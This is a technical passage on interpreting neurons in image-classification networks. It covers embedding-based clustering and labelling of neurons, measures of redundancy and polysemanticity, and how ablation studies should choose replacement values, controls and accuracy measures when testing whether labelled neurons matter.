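| D | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 1 |

With a cut-off of 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees), only the pairs A–B and C–D qualify, which gives two groups, {A, B} and {C, D}.

Raising the cut-off to 0.95 separates A from B and gives three groups. Lowering it to 0.3 links B to C. If a group is any set of neurons connected directly or through other neurons, all four then belong together, although A and D have a negative similarity. The two groups at 0.8 are fairly stable, since any cut-off between 0.35 and 0.93 would produce them, but the similarities between real neurons rarely have such a wide gap.

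### Clarity, redundancy and polysemanticity

The same embeddings give three measures of how easy the neurons are to interpret. Clarity is the average similarity between the *n* crops of one neuron:

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos\big(F(x_i),F(x_j)\big)$$

It is high when the crops all show much the same thing. Redundancy applies to a set of *m* neurons. It takes each neuron's similarity to its closest match in the set and averages the results:

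$$\text{redundancy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k}\max_{j\neq k}\, s(k,j)$$

For the four neurons above it is (0.94 + 0.94 + 0.98 + 0.98)/4, or 0.96, because each has a near twin.

To measure polysemanticity, a clustering program splits one neuron's crops into two sets and adds up the embeddings in each to get $S_1$ and $S_2$:

$$\text{polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos(S_1, S_2)$$

A hypothetical neuron E has four crops, two with embeddings at 20 degrees and two at 90. Each pair's embeddings sum to a vector in the same direction as the pair, and the cosine similarity between the two sums is 0.34, so the polysemanticity is 1 − 0.34 = 0.66. Each crop has a cosine similarity of 1 with one other crop and 0.34 with the remaining two, so the clarity is (1 + 0.34 + 0.34)/3, or 0.56.

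Dreyer and colleagues compared the measures with the judgements of more than 218 people recruited online. For similarity, participants saw three sets of ten crops, two sets from one neuron and one from another, and picked the odd one out. For clarity, they rated how easy it was to see a common theme. For polysemanticity, they counted the themes in a set of 20 crops. The computed scores correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. In the odd-one-out task, people were right 85.6% of the time, while choosing by embedding similarity was right more than 97% of the time.

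This is good evidence that the measures track what people see in the crops, though the correlations may be somewhat inflated. Dreyer and colleagues discarded 49 of the 108 sessions in the similarity study. One reason was low accuracy, which is a sensible criterion because online workers may rush. Another was that a participant's confidence didn't fall as the sets looked more alike, which favours people who answer in the expected way. Participants also judged only images, so the studies don't test whether neurons with similar crops have similar functions in the network.

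Redundancy depends on training. Dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, raised it slightly in a VGG-13, from 81.6% to 85.1%. Spare copies of a detector are useful to a network that keeps losing neurons. A penalty on activations lowered redundancy in three of four networks, and in a ResNet-34 it fell from 84.4% to 44.8%. Wide networks also tend to have higher redundancy, though this may be partly arithmetic, because a neuron with more neighbours is more likely to have a close one.

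### 146 dog neurons

CLIP-type models embed text in the same space as images, so SemanticLens can also label neurons with words. Dreyer and colleagues did this for a ResNet50v2, which is a ResNet-50 trained for longer than the standard version. They compared each neuron's vector with the embeddings of several hundred words and left out neurons that matched no word clearly better than an empty phrase.

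In the last layer, 146 of the 2,048 neurons were labelled "dog". The next most common labels were "insect" (34 neurons), "food" (32) and "bird" (31). The network was trained on ImageNet, which has more than a hundred classes for dog breeds, so it needs many ways to tell dogs apart.

The label "dog" is also questionable for one group, because the word list had no breeds and neurons for the coats of two different breeds could both end up as "dog". Dreyer and colleagues found that this network had learned specific fur textures. For instance, the standard ResNet-50 had a neuron for mop-like textures that it used for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white corded coat, while ResNet50v2 had a neuron for the Komondor alone.

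### Choices that change the groups

Dreyer and colleagues also clustered the vectors directly, without words. They used k-means, which places a number of centres chosen by the researcher among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. For ResNet50v2 they used 60 clusters in one map and 160 in another, or about 34 and 13 neurons per cluster. If the dog neurons formed clusters of average size, they would fill about four in the coarse map and eleven in the fine one. Both maps could be useful, but neither shows how many kinds of dog neuron the network has. K-means also puts every neuron in a cluster, including neurons with no clear theme.

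The choice of embedding model matters too. Dreyer and colleagues tested labels on generated pictures, much as CoSy does, on a scale from 0 for the word whose pictures excited the neuron least to 1 for the word whose pictures excited it most. Averaged over five networks and three word lists, SemanticLens labels scored 0.54 with Mobile-CLIP, 0.52 with OpenAI's CLIP and 0.49 with a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION dataset. The groups come from the same vectors as the labels, so they would probably change with the embedding model as well. For a network that detects skin cancer, Dreyer and colleagues switched to an embedding model trained on images of skin lesions. A general model may give similar vectors to two lesions that a dermatologist would never confuse.

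Results also vary by layer. In the last block of ResNet50v2, with Broden's concepts as the word list, SemanticLens labels scored 0.45 and random labels 0.09. In the first block the scores were 0.53 and 0.51, hardly better than random. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that Broden's concepts don't suit what early neurons respond to. Groups built from the first-block labels would mean very little, which is a good reason to sort neurons in early layers by eye.

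Neurons with two meanings cause trouble for any method that gives each neuron one vector. Neuron E has half its crops at 20 degrees and half at 90, so its average points at 55 degrees, where it has no crops. That average is 35 degrees from both B and C, a similarity of 0.82. This is above the cut-off of 0.8, so E links the two groups, and all five neurons become one group of dogs and cars.

A researcher could leave out neurons with high polysemanticity, but in some networks that would remove many neurons. The researcher could instead split E's crops into two sets and give E two vectors, one for each set. This describes E better but complicates ablation, since switching E off removes both meanings. The researcher would also have to choose the number of meanings, because the polysemanticity measure always splits the crops in two, whether the neuron has one theme or five.

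### Grouping images or activations instead of neurons

SemanticLens groups the neurons in a layer using the images that activate each one most strongly. Several other methods produce similar-looking maps but group something other than neurons.

Nguyen and colleagues grouped the images for a single neuron when they sorted photographs of grocery stores into ten clusters, and splitting E's crops in two also groups one neuron's images. Grouping a neuron's images can show that it has several meanings, but not which other neurons share them.

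Activation atlases group activation vectors, each of which lists the activations of every neuron in a layer at one position in an image. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) ran a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded one vector per photograph, at a random position. A program called UMAP arranged the vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The method then laid a grid over the map, averaged the vectors in each cell, and generated a picture for each average with a variant of activation maximization.

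The article compares neurons to letters and the averaged vectors to words, which reveal more about what a language can express. In one middle layer, the areas of the map that contributed most to "fireboat" showed windows, cranes and water. But each cell of an atlas is a pattern of activity across the whole layer, and the same neuron can take part in thousands of cells, so the atlas doesn't provide a list of "water neurons" to switch off. It also leaves out any pattern that the sampled photographs didn't produce.

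A fourth kind of map groups classes. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) counted how many images of each class had a given neuron among their most active. The counts for all the neurons form a vector for each class, so classes that tend to excite the same neurons lie close together.

### Similar meanings, different jobs

Dreyer and colleagues warn that semantic redundancy may not imply functional redundancy. Two neurons are semantically redundant if they respond to similar things, and functionally redundant if one can replace the other. In their example, one neuron responds to a zebra's stripes and another to the stripes of a striped boarfish. An embedding model may place both neurons close together under "stripes". But in a network that must distinguish the two animals, one neuron could count towards "zebra" and the other towards "boarfish". If a researcher switched off the zebra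 neuron, the boarfish neuron would not compensate and might even make the network more likely to confuse the two animals.

Neurons with different meanings can also support the same answer. In ResNet50v2, neurons for curved horns, palm trees, carts and Indian people all contributed to the answer "ox", because many ox photographs in ImageNet show farmers at work. Any grouping by meaning would separate these neurons.

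SemanticLens can't detect either case from its vectors, because they contain nothing about how later layers use a neuron. Clusters built from weights or from correlations between activations use other evidence. Dreyer and colleagues add a relevance score, which estimates how much a neuron contributed to the answer for a particular photograph. For "ox", the most relevant neuron accounted for as much as 60.8% of the total relevance on a single photograph in ResNet50v2, but at most 8.0% in a VGG-16. This suggests that the VGG-16 uses more neurons to recognize an ox and would be less affected by the loss of any one of them. Switching neurons off tests their contribution more directly than estimating it, and Dreyer and colleagues did this with one group in their skin-cancer network.

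## What does switching a neuron off measure?

To ablate a neuron, a researcher runs the network twice on the same photographs, once as trained and once with the neuron's output fixed at a constant *c*. The rest of the network stays as it was, and the later layers calculate their outputs as usual from whatever reaches them. If *M* is a measure of performance, such as accuracy, the effect of ablating neuron *k* is

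$$\Delta_k = M(\text{network}) - M\big(\text{network with } do(a_k = c)\big)$$

The *do* means that the researcher sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur.

Ablation supports a causal claim because it changes the neuron while keeping the photograph the same. Suppose neuron 115 fires strongly on the photographs that the network classifies as bedrooms. The bed in the picture could cause both the firing and the classification, with the neuron playing no part in the answer. Comparing photographs that excite the neuron with photographs that don't can't rule this out, because they also differ in beds, windows and much else. A trained classifier normally gives the same output every time it processes the same image, so any change in the answer after ablation must come from the change to the neuron.

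Measuring a neuron's activity and intervening on it can give conflicting evidence about its role. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identifies 36 neurons whose activity tracks speckle, a grainy image noise. Undoing the speckle's effect on those neurons did not improve the network's reconstruction of the image.

The intervention also has to change the right thing. In a plain AlexNet, zeroing a neuron's weights and bias, as Zhou and colleagues did, is the same as setting its output to zero, as Bau and colleagues did. But many newer networks use batch normalization, which rescales and shifts a neuron's output after the convolution, so zeroing the convolution's weights can leave the neuron's output at a nonzero constant. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a worse mistake in existing code for a language model. The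 code was meant to switch off single attention heads, which move information between words, but it zeroed part of the layer's output after the layer had mixed the heads together. The effects it measured correlated at only 0.057 with those of a corrected version.

Retraining the network after the ablation would instead test whether it can learn to manage without the neuron, which it often can. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues removed a quarter of the neurons from one of the two most important layers of a VGG-19. One pass through the training data brought accuracy back to within a percentage point of the original.

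### Choosing the replacement value

In work on vision neurons, switching a neuron off usually means setting its output to zero. The main alternatives are to replace the output with its mean over many images, its value on another randomly chosen image (resampling), or a constant optimized to do as little damage as possible. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between using zero and using the mean by splitting a component's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero removes both, while the mean removes only the variation.

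If a neuron has mean μ and variance σ², replacing its output with a constant *c* changes it by an average squared amount of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-c)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2$$

Replacing a neuron's output with its value from another image gives a mean squared change of 2σ², because both the old value and the new one vary. No replacement is best for every neuron, as two invented examples show. The first neuron outputs 10 on the 10% of photographs that show a bed and 0 on the rest. The second outputs 9 or 11, equally often, and the next layer's bias cancels the constant 10.

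| Replacement | Squared change, bed neuron | Squared change, 9-or-11 neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 101 |
| Mean | 9 | 1 |
| Value from another image | 18 | 2 |

Zero is a bad replacement value for the 9-or-11 neuron because the neuron never outputs anything close to it, and the next layer receives a shift ten times larger than the signal. For the bed neuron, zero is the normal output for a photograph without a bed, so setting the neuron to zero leaves its output unchanged for 90% of the photographs. Setting it to its mean of 1 adds a weak bed signal to every photograph of a kitchen or car park.

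This may explain a result from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They ablated growing numbers of neurons in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that setting neurons to their mean did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. The neurons in these networks output zero whenever their total was negative, so many probably output zero much of the time, like the bed neuron. Morcos and colleagues used zero in the rest of their experiments.

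The opposite happens in some vision transformers. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, studied register tokens, which are extra slots where the network can store information about the whole image. In a small version of DINOv3, setting the registers to zero cut classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with their averages, with random noise of similar size, or with the registers from other photographs left accuracy at about 62%. The network seems to need only plausible values in the registers, so testing with zeros alone would have overstated its dependence on what they record about each image. The other replacements can still detect real dependence. Replacing the token that summarizes the image for classification with its average cut accuracy to 0.1%, the same as setting it to zero.

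Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two sources of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the network was using. Spoofing is damage from the replacement itself, which may make a kitchen look like a bedroom to the later layers or put them in a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they choose the constant that changes the network's predictions least:

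$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\, a_k = a),\, f(x)\big)\big]$$

Here *f(x)* is the network's normal prediction, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the prediction after ablation departs from it. No replacement chosen without regard to the image can do less damage than the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, and the damage from resampling is an average over many constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, finds the constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

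In a test on GPT-2, a small language model, replacing the median component's output with the optimized constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using the mean and 18% as much as resampling. If those proportions held for vision neurons, most of the damage that ablation studies report would be due to spoofing. They may not hold, because the components tested were attention heads and whole transformer blocks, which have no particular tendency to be silent.

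Later work relies less on zero alone but does not agree on one replacement value. Parodi and colleagues cite earlier studies of language models that recommend resampling, while Li and Janson recommend the optimized constant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero but repeats its main experiments with the mean, because zero is "an arbitrary value to the model". *Thinking Sparks!* kept zero because the practical versions of mean ablation hardly distinguished one group of heads from another. Zero is a sensible first choice for a neuron that is often inactive. Trying a second replacement value is an easy check, and a large effect that appears only with zero is probably spoofing.

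### Which change to count

When Zhou and colleagues switched off neuron 115, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%. With 365 classes of equal size, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so the loss on youth hostels lowers it by only

$$\frac{23}{365} \approx 0.06 \text{ points}$$

With the neuron switched off, the network correctly classified 46 fewer of the 200 youth hostel photographs in a test set of 73,000. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the neuron hardly matters. The drop in class accuracy shows the damage, but it is measured only on images that belong to the class. If an ablation makes the network answer "bedroom" more often for all images, accuracy on bedrooms rises even though the network is no better at recognizing them.

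Bau and colleagues used balanced two-way accuracy, as in their airplane test. This measure includes such false alarms because it averages the accuracy on one class and the accuracy on all the others. Removing the four neurons in the last convolutional layer that mattered most for ski resorts lowered this score from 81.4% to 64.0%. This drop of 17.4 points can't be compared directly with the 23 points for youth hostels, because the scales differ. If the network almost never mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, it recognizes about 63% of ski resorts before the removal and about 28% after, a drop in class accuracy of roughly 35 points.

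All these measures change only when the network's answer changes. If the probability of "bedroom" falls from 90% to 50% and nothing else exceeds 30%, accuracy stays the same. The class score or probability would show this drop, which is especially useful when accuracy is already near 0% or 100%, as Huang points out. But a probability can also change because the network has become more or less confident about everything. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) froze part of the computation in a vision network and found that the average log-probability of the correct class rose while accuracy fell by about one point. They recommend also reporting the rank of the correct class among all the scores, which a general change in confidence does not affect.

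### Removing neurons and keeping only those neurons

Removing a set of neurons tests whether they are necessary, and removing all the others in the layer tests whether they are sufficient, given the rest of the network. Bau and colleagues ran both tests on the 20 neurons, out of 512, that mattered most for ski resorts. The intact network told ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy. This fell to 53.5%, close to guessing, when they removed the 20 neurons, and to 77.7% when they kept only those 20. Across all 365 classes, removing each class's top 20 neurons reduced accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

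A neuron can be sufficient without being necessary, as A and B each are when a later neuron fires whenever either of them does. If the later neuron fires only when both do, each is necessary but not sufficient. The keep-only test also checks the ranking. Bau and colleagues ranked neurons by the damage caused by switching off each one alone, which could place two neurons that substitute for each other near the bottom of the list. If the ranking had missed many such pairs, keeping only the top 20 would probably not have been enough.

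Sufficiency here is narrow. With only the 20 ski-resort neurons left in the layer, accuracy over all 365 classes fell from 53.3% to 2.1%.

### What a fair test needs

Researchers should use a neuron's label to predict the effects of an ablation before running it. For "bed", a researcher might write down that accuracy will fall on bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, but not on car parks or waterfalls. Without a written prediction, almost any result can seem to fit the label. Some class out of 365 will always be the worst affected, and a researcher can easily think of a reason why recognising a nursery or a furniture shop depends on beds.

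The worst-affected class can also lose several points of accuracy by chance. Suppose that removing a neuron changes whether the network is right on 5% of the images in every class, with gains as likely as losses. With 200 images per class, the net change is typically about 1.6 points either way, and the worst of 365 classes will lose between four and five points. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 test images each, the worst loss would be around ten points. For more than half of the neurons in the scene network's last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowers accuracy on some class by over ten points, well beyond what this kind of chance variation would produce.

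Random controls show how much damage to expect from removing any neurons at all. Zhou and colleagues removed neurons one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. After ten neurons, the class had lost more than 40 points on average, while removing random neurons made a negligible difference. One random set is not enough, though. Huang drew 1,000 sets of five heads from the whole model and another 1,000 from the same layers as the five under test. The chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41, compared with averages of 0.03 and 0.05 for the two kinds of control, and none of the 2,000 sets matched them. If *k* of *B* random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen one, the p-value is

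$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

So even if the chosen set beats all its controls, ten random sets can't give a p-value below 0.09.

Researchers should also rank neurons on one set of images and test them on another. The neurons that rank highest on any set of images do so partly by chance, so measuring their effect on the same images overstates it. Bau and colleagues ranked neurons on the training images and measured the damage on separate validation images.

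Finally, the unharmed classes matter as much as the harmed ones. An ablation that lowers accuracy equally on bedrooms, kitchens and waterfalls is little evidence about beds. Huang's five heads, for example, clearly mattered for their intended task of continuing a repeated sequence of words, but they also affected simple addition. The difference between the two tasks was not significant (p = 0.078), and it was weaker still in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). Accuracy on some classes may even improve. When Meyes and colleagues removed one neuron from a small network that reads handwritten digits, overall accuracy fell by 25.4 points, but accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7. The damaged network may simply have answered "5" more often, which two-way accuracy would help to show.

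### Damage unrelated to the concept

Even a careful random control may disturb the network too little. Labelled neurons often fire strongly, so switching them off can disturb the next layer more than switching off the same number of quiet neurons. Kousar and Zia designed a control for this problem in MambaVision, a network built from many blocks. They replaced a block's output with its mean and recorded how much that changed each channel. They then shuffled those changes among the channels. This produced a disturbance of the same size in the same place, but unrelated to what the block had computed.

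For the block whose removal did the most harm, the real ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, and the shuffled versions lowered it by 1.29 on average. The network is very sensitive to any disturbance at that point, so a study without the shuffled control would have mistaken this block for the most important one. The control doesn't always cancel the effect, though. In DeiT-Small, another vision network, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled ones. These experiments removed whole blocks, and single neurons may behave differently, but the same control would work for a group of neurons in one layer.

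### A real role that stays hidden

Conversely, a neuron may contribute to the network's output even if removing it alone changes nothing. Meyes and colleagues found that removing some pairs of neurons together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. For one pair, the network misread more than half of the images of the digit 6 only when both neurons were removed.

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two properties that are easily confused in this kind of result. A neuron is prunable if removing it hardly changes the network's output. It is redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of the activities of other neurons in its layer. A neuron can be prunable without being redundant, for example if it is the only one that detects beds but later layers give it no weight.

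A neuron can also be redundant without being prunable, which is more surprising. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation *u*, and the next layer needs *u* itself. It could give them weights of 5 and −4:

$$5u - 4u = u$$

The two neurons are perfect copies of each other, but removing the first leaves −4*u* and removing the second leaves 5*u*, so removing either one badly distorts the result. *Shannon observables* (2025) makes the same point about trained networks. Other neurons may still carry the information, but the later weights are frozen and may not be set up to use it. A large effect therefore doesn't prove that a neuron carried unique information, just as a small effect doesn't prove that it carried none.

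Casper and colleagues measured how common prunable and redundant units are in networks from a quarter to four times the standard width. To measure prunability, they switched off random units until 20% of the network's answers had changed. To measure redundancy, they counted how many units they could leave out of a layer while the rest still accounted for 95% of the variation in its activity. Doubling the width usually more than doubled the number of each. The exceptions were redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in a ResNet-56 trained on random labels. Changing only the initial weights of an AlexNet produced more of one kind and fewer of the other. So a failed ablation is weaker evidence in a wide network than in a narrow one, and two networks with the same design can respond quite differently to ablation. The prunability test treated every position in an activation map as a separate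 unit, so its counts don't apply directly to whole convolutional neurons.

*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026) examines what predicts whether a network can do without a neuron. In three convolutional networks, measures of how much input a neuron transmits and how much it overlaps with others in its layer predicted this better than how much it reveals about the correct class. A neuron can be highly informative about the class and still be easy to remove, because others in its layer carry much of the same information.

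Later layers can also hide a neuron's role. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score for "bedroom", and a neuron in a later layer responds to it by subtracting 4. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 6. Ablation measures this net effect correctly but understates the neuron's direct contribution. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the smaller drop can be explained without the later neuron reacting to the damage, because it was already opposing the first neuron. In four language models, they gradually varied the strength of an early signal instead of deleting it. Of 81 later components, 68 responded in proportion, and 52 of those opposed the signal. In their account, replacing an activation with zero, the mean or a resampled value applies different doses of the same intervention, which is another reason the results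 differ.

The evidence for vision networks is more limited, but Kousar and Zia found that removing components one at a time can greatly understate their combined effect. Removing all the blocks of one type from MambaVision reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Disturbances of the same size and alignment also had a combined effect greater than the sum of their separate effects, but only by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5.

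A neuron's importance therefore depends on which other neurons have been removed, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) emphasizes. An existing method, Neuron Shapley, averages a neuron's effect over many sets of removed neurons. A neuron with a backup then gets some credit, whereas it would score zero if it were the only one removed. Computing this average requires far more runs of the network than a single ablation.

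## Do neurons with clear labels matter to the network's decisions?

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found that neurons that respond mainly to one class matter no more to a network's overall accuracy than neurons that respond to many. A few months later, Zhou and colleagues found that removing a single-class neuron can badly damage the network's ability to recognize particular classes. The two findings are compatible, but neither shows whether a network needs single-class neurons at all.

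### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues did not use concept labels. They measured class selectivity, which compares a neuron's average activation on its favourite class with its average on all the others:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the neuron's highest average activation on any one class and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average over the remaining classes. A neuron that averages 6 on bedrooms and 2 on other scenes scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. The score is 0 for a neuron that fires equally for every class and 1 for a neuron that fires for only one class.

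Morcos and colleagues studied three networks: a fully connected network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They switched off neurons one at a time and measured how much the error on test images rose. On MNIST, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the rise in error from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, selective neurons also mattered no more than the others. The results were similar when they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which takes into account a neuron's information about several classes.

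Part of the −0.428 correlation may come from pooling the layers. Neurons in early layers are less selective, and removing them does more damage, so pooling could produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation layer by layer, they found that most of it came from the early layers and that the later layers showed no relationship. This is good evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, but much weaker evidence for their suggestion that selective neurons may be harmful.

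They also warned that activation maximization, and other methods that focus on selective neurons, could be misleading. Their measurements don't fully support this warning, as they partly acknowledge, because they did not test selectivity for features such as fur or wheels. Suppose a neuron in the CIFAR-10 network outputs 10 on cats, dogs, deer and horses and 0 on the other six classes. If we take cats as its top class, its average over the other nine is 30/9, or about 3.3. Its class selectivity is therefore only 0.5, even though the label "fur" could describe it perfectly.

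### Damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of ablation but recorded the accuracy on every class separately. They found that the bed neuron hardly affects overall accuracy but has a large effect on accuracy for youth hostels and bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 percentage points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, one neuron responds to trade signs on a white background. Without it, the network did much worse on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. These three classes have little in common except lettering, so the pattern would look arbitrary if we didn't know which images the neuron responds to.

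Such examples could be unusual, so the experiments on whole layers are more important. Zhou and colleagues removed the neurons whose loss hurt each class most, one after another. Removing the first five lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, far more than removing random neurons did. Some of the gap probably arises because they chose the neurons using the same photographs they used to measure the damage, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The experiment shows that each class depends heavily on a few neurons, but not that those neurons have clear labels, because they were chosen only by how much damage their removal caused.

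Zhou and colleagues compared each neuron's highest IoU with the effect of removing it. Removing neurons that matched a concept more closely tended to reduce overall accuracy less, but to reduce accuracy more in the worst-affected class. Class selectivity showed the same pattern, with a stronger link to the loss in the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a neuron for a concept contributes to many classes, as a bed neuron would to bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels. The total size of a neuron's weights also predicted both kinds of accuracy loss, though it doesn't show what the neuron represents.

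In the most convincing test, Zhou and colleagues used each neuron's concept scores to predict which class its ablation would damage most. They trained five AlexNets from different random starting weights. Using the neurons of three of these networks, they trained a simple classifier to predict the most damaged class from a neuron's IoU with every Broden concept. The classifier was right for 38.67% of the 512 neurons in the other two networks. A random guess among 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time, although always guessing the most commonly damaged class would do somewhat better.

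Predictions based on class selectivity were right for 38.08% of the 512 neurons, only three neurons fewer than predictions based on concept scores. So knowing which objects a neuron matches is about as useful here as knowing which scenes activate it. But the concept classifier used the full list of scores, and a single label would probably be less predictive. The classifier was also wrong for about six in ten neurons.

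Zhou and colleagues also tested whether random mixtures of neurons would give similar results to single neurons. They applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, which produces as many new directions as there are neurons, each a mixture of many neurons. Switching off one of these directions reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class less than switching off a single neuron did. This suggests that individual neurons in these networks are more specialized than random mixtures of them.

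### How both findings can be right

Suppose removing neuron A lowers a network's accuracy by 20 points on each of three scene classes and has no effect on the others, while removing neuron B lowers it by half a point on all 365. Overall accuracy then falls by 60/365, or 0.16 points, without A and by 0.5 points without B. B matters more to overall accuracy, even though removing A does more damage to the worst-affected class. If selective neurons are mostly like A, removing more selective neurons will do less damage overall but more damage to particular classes. Zhou and colleagues found both patterns in the same network, so they confirmed the earlier result as well as qualifying it.

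This explanation works better for 365 or 1,000 classes than for ten. On CIFAR-10, if removing a neuron lowered accuracy on one class by 20 points, overall accuracy would fall by two points, which should be easy to detect. Something else must help explain why selective neurons seemed unimportant in CIFAR-10 networks.

Removing a selective neuron may have little effect because other neurons do the same job. The CIFAR-10 network had up to 512 neurons in a layer for only ten classes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite experiments by Amjad and colleagues, who also found selective neurons unimportant when they removed one neuron at a time. When they removed many together, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial.

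Batch normalization is another possible reason. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks and found that it made neurons less selective. Zhou and colleagues' main AlexNet did not have it. When they added it, removing a single neuron did less damage to any one class, in every convolutional layer. Dropout in the last convolutional layer had a larger effect there and greatly reduced the number of neurons that network dissection could label. It also made neurons one layer earlier more important to particular classes. How much a labelled neuron matters therefore depends partly on how researchers trained the network.

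### What the ski-resort neurons detect

Bau and colleagues extended the class-by-class approach to VGG-16. The four neurons that mattered most for recognising ski resorts had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the 20 most important neurons for this class brought accuracy on ski resorts close to chance, but lowered accuracy across all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

The other classes also depended heavily on about 20 neurons each. Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detectors are not spurious and that they break scene recognition into simpler parts.

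The damage is clear, but Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons by their effect on recognising ski resorts and read the labels afterwards. "Snow" is a persuasive match because it fits ski resorts much better than it fits most scenes, but "trees" and "houses" would have seemed just as sensible for a village or a campsite. The four plausible labels are therefore weaker evidence than if someone had predicted them in advance.

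Across the whole layer, neurons that ranked among the four most important for many classes tended to match their concepts more closely, as measured by IoU, than neurons that were important for only one class or none. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that concept neurons contribute to many classes. But the pattern may partly reflect how common the concepts are. Trees appear in many kinds of scene, so a tree neuron has more chances to matter, and the segmentation model may also outline trees more accurately than rare objects.

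Bau and colleagues found further evidence by altering images instead of switching neurons off. Changes too small to see made the network classify a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree neurons fell, while neurons for beds, heads and sofas became active in places where the photograph showed none of these. Over 1,000 altered images, the neurons whose activations changed most were the ones that mattered most to the original class and to the new one. An alteration designed to change the classification should affect whichever neurons determine it, so this result supports the ranking by importance more than the labels.

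Leavitt and Morcos describe a stronger test. A researcher would start with neurons selective for a feature, such as curves, and predict that removing them will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. The researcher would then compare the effect with that of removing a combination of neurons that represents curves. This is a stricter comparison than the one with random directions, which were not chosen to represent anything.

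In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle chose which neurons to switch off before measuring the effect on accuracy. Their network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without class labels. They used a separate set of test images to identify neurons selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They then switched off the neurons selective for one of these categories throughout the network and measured the loss of accuracy on each of 1,000 ImageNet classes.

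The losses from removing the face neurons correlated at −0.21 with those from removing the scene neurons, and the average correlation across all pairs of sets was 0.02. So removing different sets of neurons damaged different classes, as expected if selectivity is related to function. However, the sets were large. In one layer, 35.7% of all neurons were selective for one of the four categories, so the result is only weak evidence about any single neuron.

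### Does a network need selective neurons?

In all these ablations, the network was trained with the neuron in place, so the weights in later layers had adjusted to its output. If removing the neuron hurts performance, this network uses it. Networks in general may not need such a neuron, because a different training run might have produced an equally accurate network that recognizes beds from weak signals spread across fifty neurons. A network may also need to detect beds but perform just as well without one bed neuron, because it has others.

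Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested whether networks need selective neurons by changing the training itself. They added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\overline{\text{selectivity}}$$

The bar means the average over the neurons in each layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They left out the output layer, where neurons have to be selective because each one stands for a class. The table shows the results of penalizing selectivity.

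| Network and training images | Change in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
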